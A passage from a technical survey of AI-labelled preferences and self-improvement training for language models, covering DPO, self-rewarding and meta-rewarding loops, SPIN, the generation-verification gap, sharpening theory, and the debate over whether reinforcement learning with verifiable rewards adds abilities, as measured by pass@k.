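Recent work that tests a wider range of skills, including reasoning, tends to favour a mixture of human and AI labels. According to Lambert, the best results come from sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. A comparison may be difficult if the judge's verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped. This happened for 18% of pairs with the largest PaLM 2 judge. If people labelled only those pairs, the average cost at Lee and colleagues' prices would be $0.06 + 0.18 × $0.67, or about $0.18 per pair, roughly a quarter of the cost of having people label every pair. This approach would miss pairs where the judge is wrong in both orders, for example because it prefers the longer answer.

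Human labels on a random sample can reveal such errors and correct for them on average. Suppose a judge prefers a new model to an old one in 60% of 100,000 comparisons. On a random 1,000 of these, it prefers the new model 61% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The corrected estimate is

60% + (55% − 61%) = 54%.

This correction is useful only if the judge is fairly accurate on individual pairs. If the judge disagrees with people on a tenth of the sample, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.6 for the 1,000 human labels alone. If it disagrees on a quarter, which is typical of the judges in Lee and colleagues' tests, the standard error is also 1.6, so the 100,000 AI labels add nothing. Giving the AI labels less weight would reduce the standard error to about 1.4.

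Errors in training labels are harder to correct than errors in an average, because the developer must know which pairs the judge gets wrong. This is feasible for a bias that is easy to measure, such as one related to length, but much harder for a vague preference about tone.

Developers' published descriptions show that they use both human and AI preference labels. According to Lambert, NVIDIA still combined purchased human preferences with model judgments for several models released after Nemotron-4 340B. Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI, has revised its principles, and has experimented with principles written by members of the public. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consult written policies on how they should behave. These descriptions rarely include experiments that vary only the share of human labels, and Lambert knows of no study that has measured the best balance across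 many kinds of task. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the large laboratories' continued spending on human labels reflects a measured advantage.

The academic papers do not claim that AI judgments can fully replace human labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* presents its AI judge as a way to cut costs and run controlled comparisons. Lee and colleagues, whose results are the best evidence for AI labels, say that trained human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

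## Can a model go on improving by judging its own answers?

Lee and colleagues trained a model on its own scores for a single round. If such training also makes the model a better judge, it can score the next round's answers more accurately and improve again. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Others have since rerun their loop on newer models and found several reasons why it stalls.

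### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a base model, and fine-tuned it on two seed sets from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had ranked the answers. One set held 3,200 instructions with top-ranked human answers, and the other held 1,630 examples of judging answers. Open Assistant doesn't include reasons for the rankings, so a tuned Llama 2 wrote a justification and a score for each answer. The researchers kept these only where the scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

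Each round then has five steps.

1. A separate model that never changes, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts by the Self-Instruct method.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the prompt if they tie.
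5. The model trains on these pairs. The resulting model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

How often the judge agrees with people depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. Before the model had seen any judging examples, it matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when the prompt told it to score answers by adding up points, but on only 26.6% when the prompt described five levels of quality instead.

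### Direct preference optimisation

The training in step 5 uses a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers maximise a reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a frozen reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible model under this rule is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

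where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

So any model implies a reward, which is high for answers that the model has made more probable than they were in the reference model. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry rule. If y_w is the better answer and y_l the worse one, the loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) is again the Bradley-Terry probability and

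m = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

At the start of training the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the six-minute egg answer twice as probable and the twelve-minute answer half as probable. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, m is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the loss falls only to 0.63. For σ(m) to reach 0.9, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes to each token can produce a factor this large. If both answers have 200 tokens, each token of the better one needs to become only about 6% more probable and each token of the worse one about 5% less probable.

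Each step moves the model's weights in the direction

β σ(−m) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

The factor σ(−m) gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The bracketed expression raises the probability of the better answer and lowers the probability of the worse one, so its two terms nearly cancel when the answers are almost the same. The labels record only which answer was preferred, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

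The training data needs to include the worse answers as well as the best. Yuan and colleagues found that adding only the best answers to the fine-tuning data did not help. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on the model's top-rated answers raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.0% to 7.3% in two rounds, but by the fourth round the rate had fallen to 5.6%.

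### What the first loop achieved

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is supervised tuning on human examples. Only the second and third used self-judged data, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs respectively.

| | After seed tuning | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses against the previous model | – | 55.5% to 11.7% | 47.7% to 12.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
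| Average answer length, presumably in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The final win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%) on the same leaderboard. But these win rates lack the length correction that AlpacaEval 2 later offered, and the model's answers had more than doubled in length. GPT-4 was the grader in both kinds of comparison. The researchers also judged answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and ranked the models in the same order. This gives the result some support, although people also tend to favor longer answers.

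Two rounds of self-judgment made the model a slightly better judge, adding 3 points to its agreement with human rankings. The judging examples had already raised that agreement much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. None of the new training pairs involved judging, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

When Yuan and colleagues broke down the model's AlpacaEval results by topic, they found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10, its score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose slightly, from 3.83 to 4.17. Its scores on GSM8K and Natural Questions, which have answer keys, fell. They conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, which is again the elicitation view.

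The loop also had outside help. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had been trained on a large set of human preference labels. Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model every 200 training steps, and the researchers used its judgments to decide when to stop each round.

### When the judge does not keep up

Training on pairs of answers does not directly train the model to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the loop for four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the model's judging on 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had labelled. The model agreed with GPT-4 on 57%, 53%, 56% and 53% of the pairs in successive rounds. The sampling error with so few pairs is nearly 4 points, but there is no sign of improvement.

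The remedy was to give the same model a third role, as a judge of judgments. The model scores each answer 11 times, and the program picks the answer whose scores differ most. The model then compares the written judgments of that answer two at a time and decides which one applies the scoring rules more accurately. The best and worst judgments become a preference pair, and the model trains on these pairs along with the usual pairs of answers.

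After four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the plain loop. It is less certain that better judging caused the gain, because the two methods' judges agreed with GPT-4 almost equally often in the last round (64.5% and 64.4%) on pairs that each judge had chosen itself.

The third role soon developed its own bias toward higher scores. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate a good answer from a better one. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

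Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found another sign of unreliable judging. A model trained by direct preference optimisation has two measures of an answer's quality, the score it gives when prompted as a judge and the reward implied by its probabilities. In three rounds of the plain loop on Mistral-7B, the two measures disagreed about which answer was better in 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

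The judge was probably the weaker of the two. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known labels, it was right only about 50% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues let the implied reward pick the pairs instead, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.7% to 14.2% in three rounds, while the plain loop ended where it had started. (Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a self-rewarding loop can recover from a poor start, but their reward is the model's own log-probability and not a judge's score.)

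Zhou and colleagues penalize disagreement between the two measures and train only on pairs where they agree. They also average four judging prompts and slightly reduce the preference for long answers. Their method raised the win rate to 24.9%. Removing any single component lowered it by at most 2.5 points, so none of them alone explains the result. Both measures come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, but on RewardBench, labels were correct more often when the measures agreed than when either was used alone.

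If self-judgment holds the loop back, a good outside judge should do better. Wang and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter judge model did better than self-judgment, but a 6-billion-parameter version did not. Zhou and colleagues' outside reward model also beat the plain loop on Mistral-7B, reaching 15.9%. In the Llama-3 experiments, however, a 34-billion-parameter reward model gave a lower win rate after one round than Meta-Rewarding did, perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers.

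### When the best and worst answers grow alike

A loop can also stall because the model's worst answers improve along with its best. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score both answers in each pair during four rounds of the plain loop on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the two scores shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more alike.

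Similar answers weaken the training signal because the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between those terms is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. Their bound does not show how quickly learning slows. In their run, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate still rose in every round, from 11.0% to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%, while the scores on two other chat tests peaked in the third round. A narrow gap probably also does harm because a noisy judge is more likely to rank two close answers in the wrong order, and the loss treats that pair like any other.

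Their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, widens the gap from both ends.

1. The initial model and the current model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores them all. The best of the current model's answers becomes the better one in the pair. The lowest-scoring of all 14, usually from the initial model, becomes the worse one.
2. The researchers train a temporary "future" model on these pairs.
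3. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above its own best, that answer replaces it in the pair.
4. The current model trains on the improved pairs, and the future model is no longer needed.

Two rounds of this gave a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for four rounds of the plain loop, which train the same number of models. Most of the gain came from the old answers, since using them without the future model gave 29.1% after four rounds. The advantage almost disappeared with Llama 3.1 70B, where the plain loop reached 32.9% in its best round and the new method reached 33.7%.

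### When the answers grow longer

A judge's bias towards long answers can build up from round to round and make the model appear to improve more than it has. When Zhou and colleagues ran the plain loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds, the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters and the uncorrected win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. The length-corrected win rate started at 23.5%, peaked at 26.7% after the first round and then fell to 24.0%.

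*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* introduced a simple rule to counter this. The rule picks the shortest of the answers scored near the top as the better one, and the longest of those scored near the bottom as the worse one. Suppose the scores for a prompt run from 2.8 to 4.8 and the rule covers the top and bottom tenth of that range. The better answer is the shortest of those scoring at least 4.6, and the worse answer is the longest of those scoring at most 3.0.

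With this rule, answers stayed at around 2,000 characters for four rounds, but in the last round of Meta-Rewarding it had to be adjusted to cover 40% of the range at each end to keep them that short. A wider setting also lets the program choose answers that the judge clearly rated lower. In the plain loop's fourth round, widening it from 10% to 30% cut the average length from 2,005 to 1,806 characters. The length-corrected win rate barely changed, but the uncorrected win rate fell from 35.4% to 32.0%.

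### A fixed target instead of a judge

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) avoid self-judgment. Their method, SPIN, uses an instruction dataset that already contains good answers, which they describe as human-annotated. It pairs each of these with the model's own answer to the same prompt and always treats the dataset's answer as better. Training uses the same loss as direct preference optimisation, with the previous round's model as the reference. In one example, the prompt was about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The starting model's answer gave exact but invented percentages, while the dataset's answer suggested buses and included a note that no current data was available.

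SPIN has a built-in stopping point. Once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's, an answer is as likely to be the preferred one in a training pair as the rejected one, so the updates that raise its probability and those that lower it cancel on average. Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum only at this point, so the dataset sets the limit. A model that judges its own answers has no such fixed target, but nothing outside the model corrects its judgments.

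The SPIN experiments used a version of Mistral-7B and 50,000 examples from a dataset it had already been fine-tuned on. Further ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset brought no gain or lowered the scores. SPIN raised the model's average on a leaderboard of standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, with especially large gains on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model can evidently get more out of good answers by contrasting them with its own. But when Wang and colleagues ran SPIN for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 6.0% to 6.8%, far below the plain self-rewarding loop's. They attribute the difference to SPIN's use of a fixed set of good answers, which can't improve as the model does.

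### Did any loop keep improving?

The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The graders and seed sets differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Loop and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop with length rule, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-Rewarding, same model | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
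| Plain loop, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| With the initial model's answers, same model | 8.7 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Plain loop, Mistral-7B | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 | – |
| With consistent rewards, same model | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 | – |
| Plain loop, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | – |
| With consistent rewards, same model | 22.1 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 35.0 | – |

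Meta-Rewarding and the consistent-reward version on Mistral-7B were still gaining strongly when they ended. The other two modified loops had slowed to gains of 0.9 and 0.2 points. The longest runs had only four rounds, so it's unclear whether the first two loops would have levelled off soon afterwards.

A stronger starting model seems to help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the plain loop raised the length-corrected win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 3.0% to 3.4% in its best round, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 20.0% to 35.6%.

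The seed data may matter as much. Wang and colleagues also ran the plain loop on a Mistral-7B model, and its win rate rose from 12.7% to 25.5%, although Zhou and colleagues had found no lasting gain with a model of the same family and size. Wang and colleagues took many of their seed answers from those GPT-4 had rated highest in UltraFeedback, and used GPT-4o to check their judging examples. Some of the model's standards for judging its own answers may therefore have come from the same family of models that graded the final test.

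The gains were much smaller on tests with an answer key. In Wang and colleagues' runs on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53.0% to 55.0% with the plain loop and to 56.3% with Temporal Self-Rewarding. Three rounds with consistent rewards more than doubled Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but its GSM8K score went from 36.6% to 36.5%.

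## How much can a model's own judgment add in principle?

The loops in the previous section changed several things at once, so a higher score after a round could come from a good judge, effective training, or answers in the format the test required. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) isolated the judge's contribution in *Mind the Gap* by measuring it before any training.

### The generation-verification gap

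Suppose a model answers a question many times and then judges its own answers. The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the answers after reweighting them by the model's verdicts, minus their average quality before. If the judge only accepts or rejects, reweighting means keeping the accepted answers. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

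gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / [pa + (1 − p)b].

In the opening section's example, p was 30%, a was 80% and b was 20%, which gives a gap of 33 percentage points. The gap is zero if the answers are all right or all wrong, and negative if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Training that reproduced the accepted answers perfectly would raise the model's accuracy by the gap.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model judge its own answers. On mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap whenever they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The gaps were modest. In one comparison of Qwen-2 models, the best single judging method produced a gap of 5.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.7 at 7 billion and 2.5 at 72 billion.

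The gap is smaller for the largest model partly because it makes fewer mistakes, so Song and colleagues also divided each question's gap by the share of answers that were wrong. With some judging methods, this relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining. They report that the smallest models gained nothing from almost any method, although the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 has a gap of 3.4 points in one of their tables. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was wider with a larger judge but narrower with a model that answered better, because its mistakes were harder to spot.

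The task mattered even more than the model. The table shows accuracy and gap, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models on the factual test Natural Questions and on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

| | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions, gap | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku, accuracy | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Sudoku, gap | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

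A model that doesn't know a fact has little chance of recognising it among its own guesses, so judging adds almost nothing on Natural Questions. Sudoku answers are easier to check, since a finished grid only has to be searched for repeated numbers. The largest model could nearly triple its Sudoku accuracy by judging its own answers, but the smaller ones couldn't check reliably enough to benefit. Song and colleagues suspect that models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but very little checked Sudoku.

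They also trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own accepted answers to GSM8K problems, for several rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every model size. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap could account for, because they had learned to put the answer in the place the test checked. Comparing only the scores would have made this look like an improvement in mathematics.

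### Why the gap closes

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model is trained to match the mix of accepted answers exactly, its odds of being right double each round, because right answers are twice as likely to be accepted. Accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% over three rounds, and approaches 100% as long as the judge keeps these acceptance rates.

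If the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers and only 40% of right ones on a fifth of the questions, perhaps because it shares a common misconception with the model, the odds of a right answer on those questions halve each round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the judge is reliable | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| Accuracy where it prefers the wrong answer | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 0% |
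| Overall accuracy | 50% | 60% | 68% | 73% | 80% |
| Answers the judge accepts | 60% | 67% | 72% | 76% | 80% |

Overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%, and the remaining errors become harder to correct. By the tenth round, the model answers a misjudged question correctly only about once in 1,000 attempts, so even a much better judge would rarely have a correct answer to accept. The last row is the same for both kinds of question, so anyone who watched only the judge's verdicts would see steady improvement on both.

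A loop stalls when the remaining errors are ones its judge accepts. This fits the results of Song and colleagues, whose models became less likely over successive rounds to produce a correct answer at least once in many attempts. The researchers suggest that the models were converging on wrong answers to some questions because they failed to identify rare correct ones.

Combining judging methods helped somewhat, because their verdicts overlapped less than one might expect. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed two different checks, the best pair of checks raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gap from 5.3 to 7.7 points. But any error that passes both of the model's checks remains.

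### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this kind of training "sharpening". It moves probability onto answers the model already rates highly. The rating can be a judge's score, but their theory uses the simplest one, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

One version of sharpening squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model is asked how long to boil a soft egg, and it outputs "six minutes" 70% of the time and "twelve minutes" 30% of the time. The squares are 0.49 and 0.09, so "six minutes" rises to 84%. Training on the model's answers without selecting among them would have left it at 70%. The same operation would strengthen "twelve minutes" if that had been the more likely answer at the start.

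Taking the most probable token at each step requires no training, but it doesn't always produce the model's most probable answer. Suppose an answer starts with "The" 60% of the time and "About" 40% of the time. After "The", the model divides its probability equally among three answers, so each has 20%. After "About", it almost always continues the same way, and that answer has 36%. The token-by-token method picks "The" and so misses the most probable answer. Huang and colleagues prove that this method is sure to find the top answer once that answer has a probability above one half, and sharpening aims to raise it above that level.

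They also tested the idea on seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. This often did better than choosing the answer token by token, and fine-tuning on the selected answers improved the models they tried it on. High probability was a useful but imperfect sign of a right answer on these tasks.

Sharpening by sampling has a condition, which Huang and colleagues call coverage. In plain words, the model must already write its top-rated answer often enough for sampling to find it. If the answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, the search takes about 1,000 attempts on average. They measure this by the coverage coefficient

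C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*|x),

where π(y*|x) is the probability the model gives to its top-rated answer y* to prompt x. A few difficult prompts can dominate this average. If the top answer has a probability of one half on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the remaining 1%, C is about 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this under some further assumptions about the model. But coverage concerns the answer the model rates highest, and nothing in the definition requires that answer to be correct.

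### What the guarantees for repeated rounds assume

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round of training. Fu and colleagues extended the theory to repeated self-rewarding, with the current model's log-probability as the reward in each round. Their result bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n examples each, and leaving out logarithmic factors, this share is at most of the order of

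[1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)] / (γδ√n),

where κ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model. The term with κ shrinks exponentially from round to round, which is why Fu and colleagues say that the process overcomes a poor start. The rest of the bound shrinks only with more examples per round.

The proof makes three assumptions. Training must be able to reach the ideal model for each round. The top answer must have a probability of at least c on every prompt in every round, and its log-probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least γ. The condition on c is hard to meet for long texts. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of only about 1 in 29,000.

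This condition also applies to the starting model, so κ can't be larger than 1/c. The term with κ is then never larger than the 1/√c beside it, so extra rounds can at best halve the bound, and the guarantee is weaker than the exponential suggests. It also guarantees confidence rather than correctness. A model that always wrongly names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania satisfies it perfectly on that question.

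### Can a model learn from information it already has?

There is a general objection to all self-training. Let W be some fact about the world, M the model and D the data it writes. If D depends on W only through M, the data-processing inequality of information theory gives

I(W; D) ≤ I(W; M),

where I(W; D) measures how much D reveals about W. Whatever the model writes, and however it sorts and rewrites it, the result can't reveal more about the world than the model already did. The random numbers used in sampling make no difference, because they carry no information about the world either.

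This argument implies that a model can't use its own judgment to learn facts its training gave it no information about. If nothing in its training bears on the capital of Tanzania, generating and judging a thousand guesses won't settle the question. The near-zero gaps on Natural Questions are what we would expect if this is right. The argument also allows each round to lose information, as happens when models train repeatedly on their own unchecked text.

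But the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer. The clues of a proper Sudoku puzzle determine its solution, so the solution adds no information in the sense of information theory, but someone who wants the finished grid still has to work it out. The same is true of 17 × 24 for anyone who knows how to multiply, and of a theorem for anyone who knows the axioms. A model can use computation to work through such problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train on them, so that it later produces the answer quickly or follows the right method more often.

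Huang and colleagues therefore describe self-improvement as a computational problem rather than a statistical one. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer can be extremely hard. Training saves the result of that search. So the information argument sets no useful limit for tasks such as mathematics, where a great deal follows from a few rules. Improvement on these tasks still isn't guaranteed, because the model must come across good answers and recognise them.

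The objection also applies only to a closed loop, and most of the loops described so far drew on some outside source.

### Counting what a model can reach

Whether a model comes across good answers at all depends on how many attempts it gets. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

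pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 40% and pass@100 is 99.4%. In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c that succeed, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include at least one success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, because 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success.

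Average pass@k over many problems can rank two models differently depending on k. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has a pass@1 and a pass@100 of 50%. A model that solves every problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 99.4%.

The faulty judge in the earlier example produces the same reversal. Over ten rounds, pass@1 rises from 50% to 80%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 84%. The drop comes from the fifth of the questions that the judge gets wrong, where the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts falls from near certainty to 22%.

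### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

With a reliable answer key, training no longer depends on a faulty judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a key, rewarding an answer only if it matches a known result or passes a program's tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, rather than widening the range of problems it can solve.

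They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could also solve almost every problem that its trained version could.

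Lucky guesses could produce such a result, since a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

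*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from evidence about the model's internals. It reports that this kind of training improved behaviour by changing output probabilities, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the fall in pass@k hides real gains. In a typical run, the model attempts each problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, or effectively 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers more alike and worsen its performance on other problems.

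Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B support part of this. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. A method that gives most weight to such problems raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%. On three other tests, pass@256 changed by at most 0.4 points, so the method's main effect there was to prevent the loss.

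Neither side can distinguish a very rare solution from an impossible one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 256 attempts will all fail 77% of the time. A problem that "became solvable" may therefore have gone from a 0.1% success rate to 5%. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) acknowledges this limit, treating scores over many attempts as the clearest available proxy but not as proof of a new reasoning strategy.

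The distinction may also matter little for long solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the chain's length. If a solution has 20 independent steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds in 0.08% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 12%, and at 99% in 82%. Training that only makes the model more reliable at steps it already knows can therefore let it complete whole solutions that it almost never completed before.

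The pattern Yue and colleagues found also appears in tool-use tasks. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three multi-step tool-use tests. In 36 of the 42 pairings of model and test, the base model gained more from extra attempts after adjusting for its lower starting accuracy, though this doesn't mean it always solved more tasks in the end. The effect was strongest in large models. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model completed over 85% of tasks within 128 attempts, while the finished model completed 56%. The share of tasks completed on every attempt rose from 0% in the base model to 26% in the finished one, but the share never completed also rose, from 12% to 44%.

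This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, because the models' developers haven't fully disclosed their training, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning as well. Oh and colleagues also used different setups for the two kinds of model. They gave the base models a simple prompt and a more forgiving way of calling tools, but not the finished models, because these changes made them worse. They also turned off the finished models' extended reasoning in the main comparison.

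A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a possible middle position in which reinforcement learning sharpens what a model already does well, but may also produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues tested something close to this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). They trained small models from scratch on nine million text puzzles, set in a world simple enough to control completely. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best choice is to try the hammer.

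The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, then applied a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same puzzle, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the training games, the model learned it in nine of ten runs with small groups. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, the model learned it in none of 90 runs, and reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer.

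The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning when that number was about 35. For a group of N attempts, the probability of at least one win is pass@N, so the prediction depends on how often the base model succeeds and how many groups it gets. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and trains in groups of eight, it needs about 4,400 groups to expect 35 successful ones. The exact threshold changed with the training method and model size, and nobody has shown that it carries over to large language models.

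With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before, so the earlier failures in this case came from too little training rather than a limit on the model's abilities. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one type of obstacle during reinforcement learning, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned from other obstacles to change tools after repeated failure.

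## What happens when a model sets its own problems and checks them by agreement with itself?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs an answer key, which someone has to supply. An easy substitute is the model's own most common answer. Developers sample several answers to a question, treat the most frequent one as correct, and reward the model for agreeing with it. In some systems the model also writes the questions, so people supply neither problems nor answers.

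### What a majority vote adds

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p on each attempt. The majority of five attempts is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

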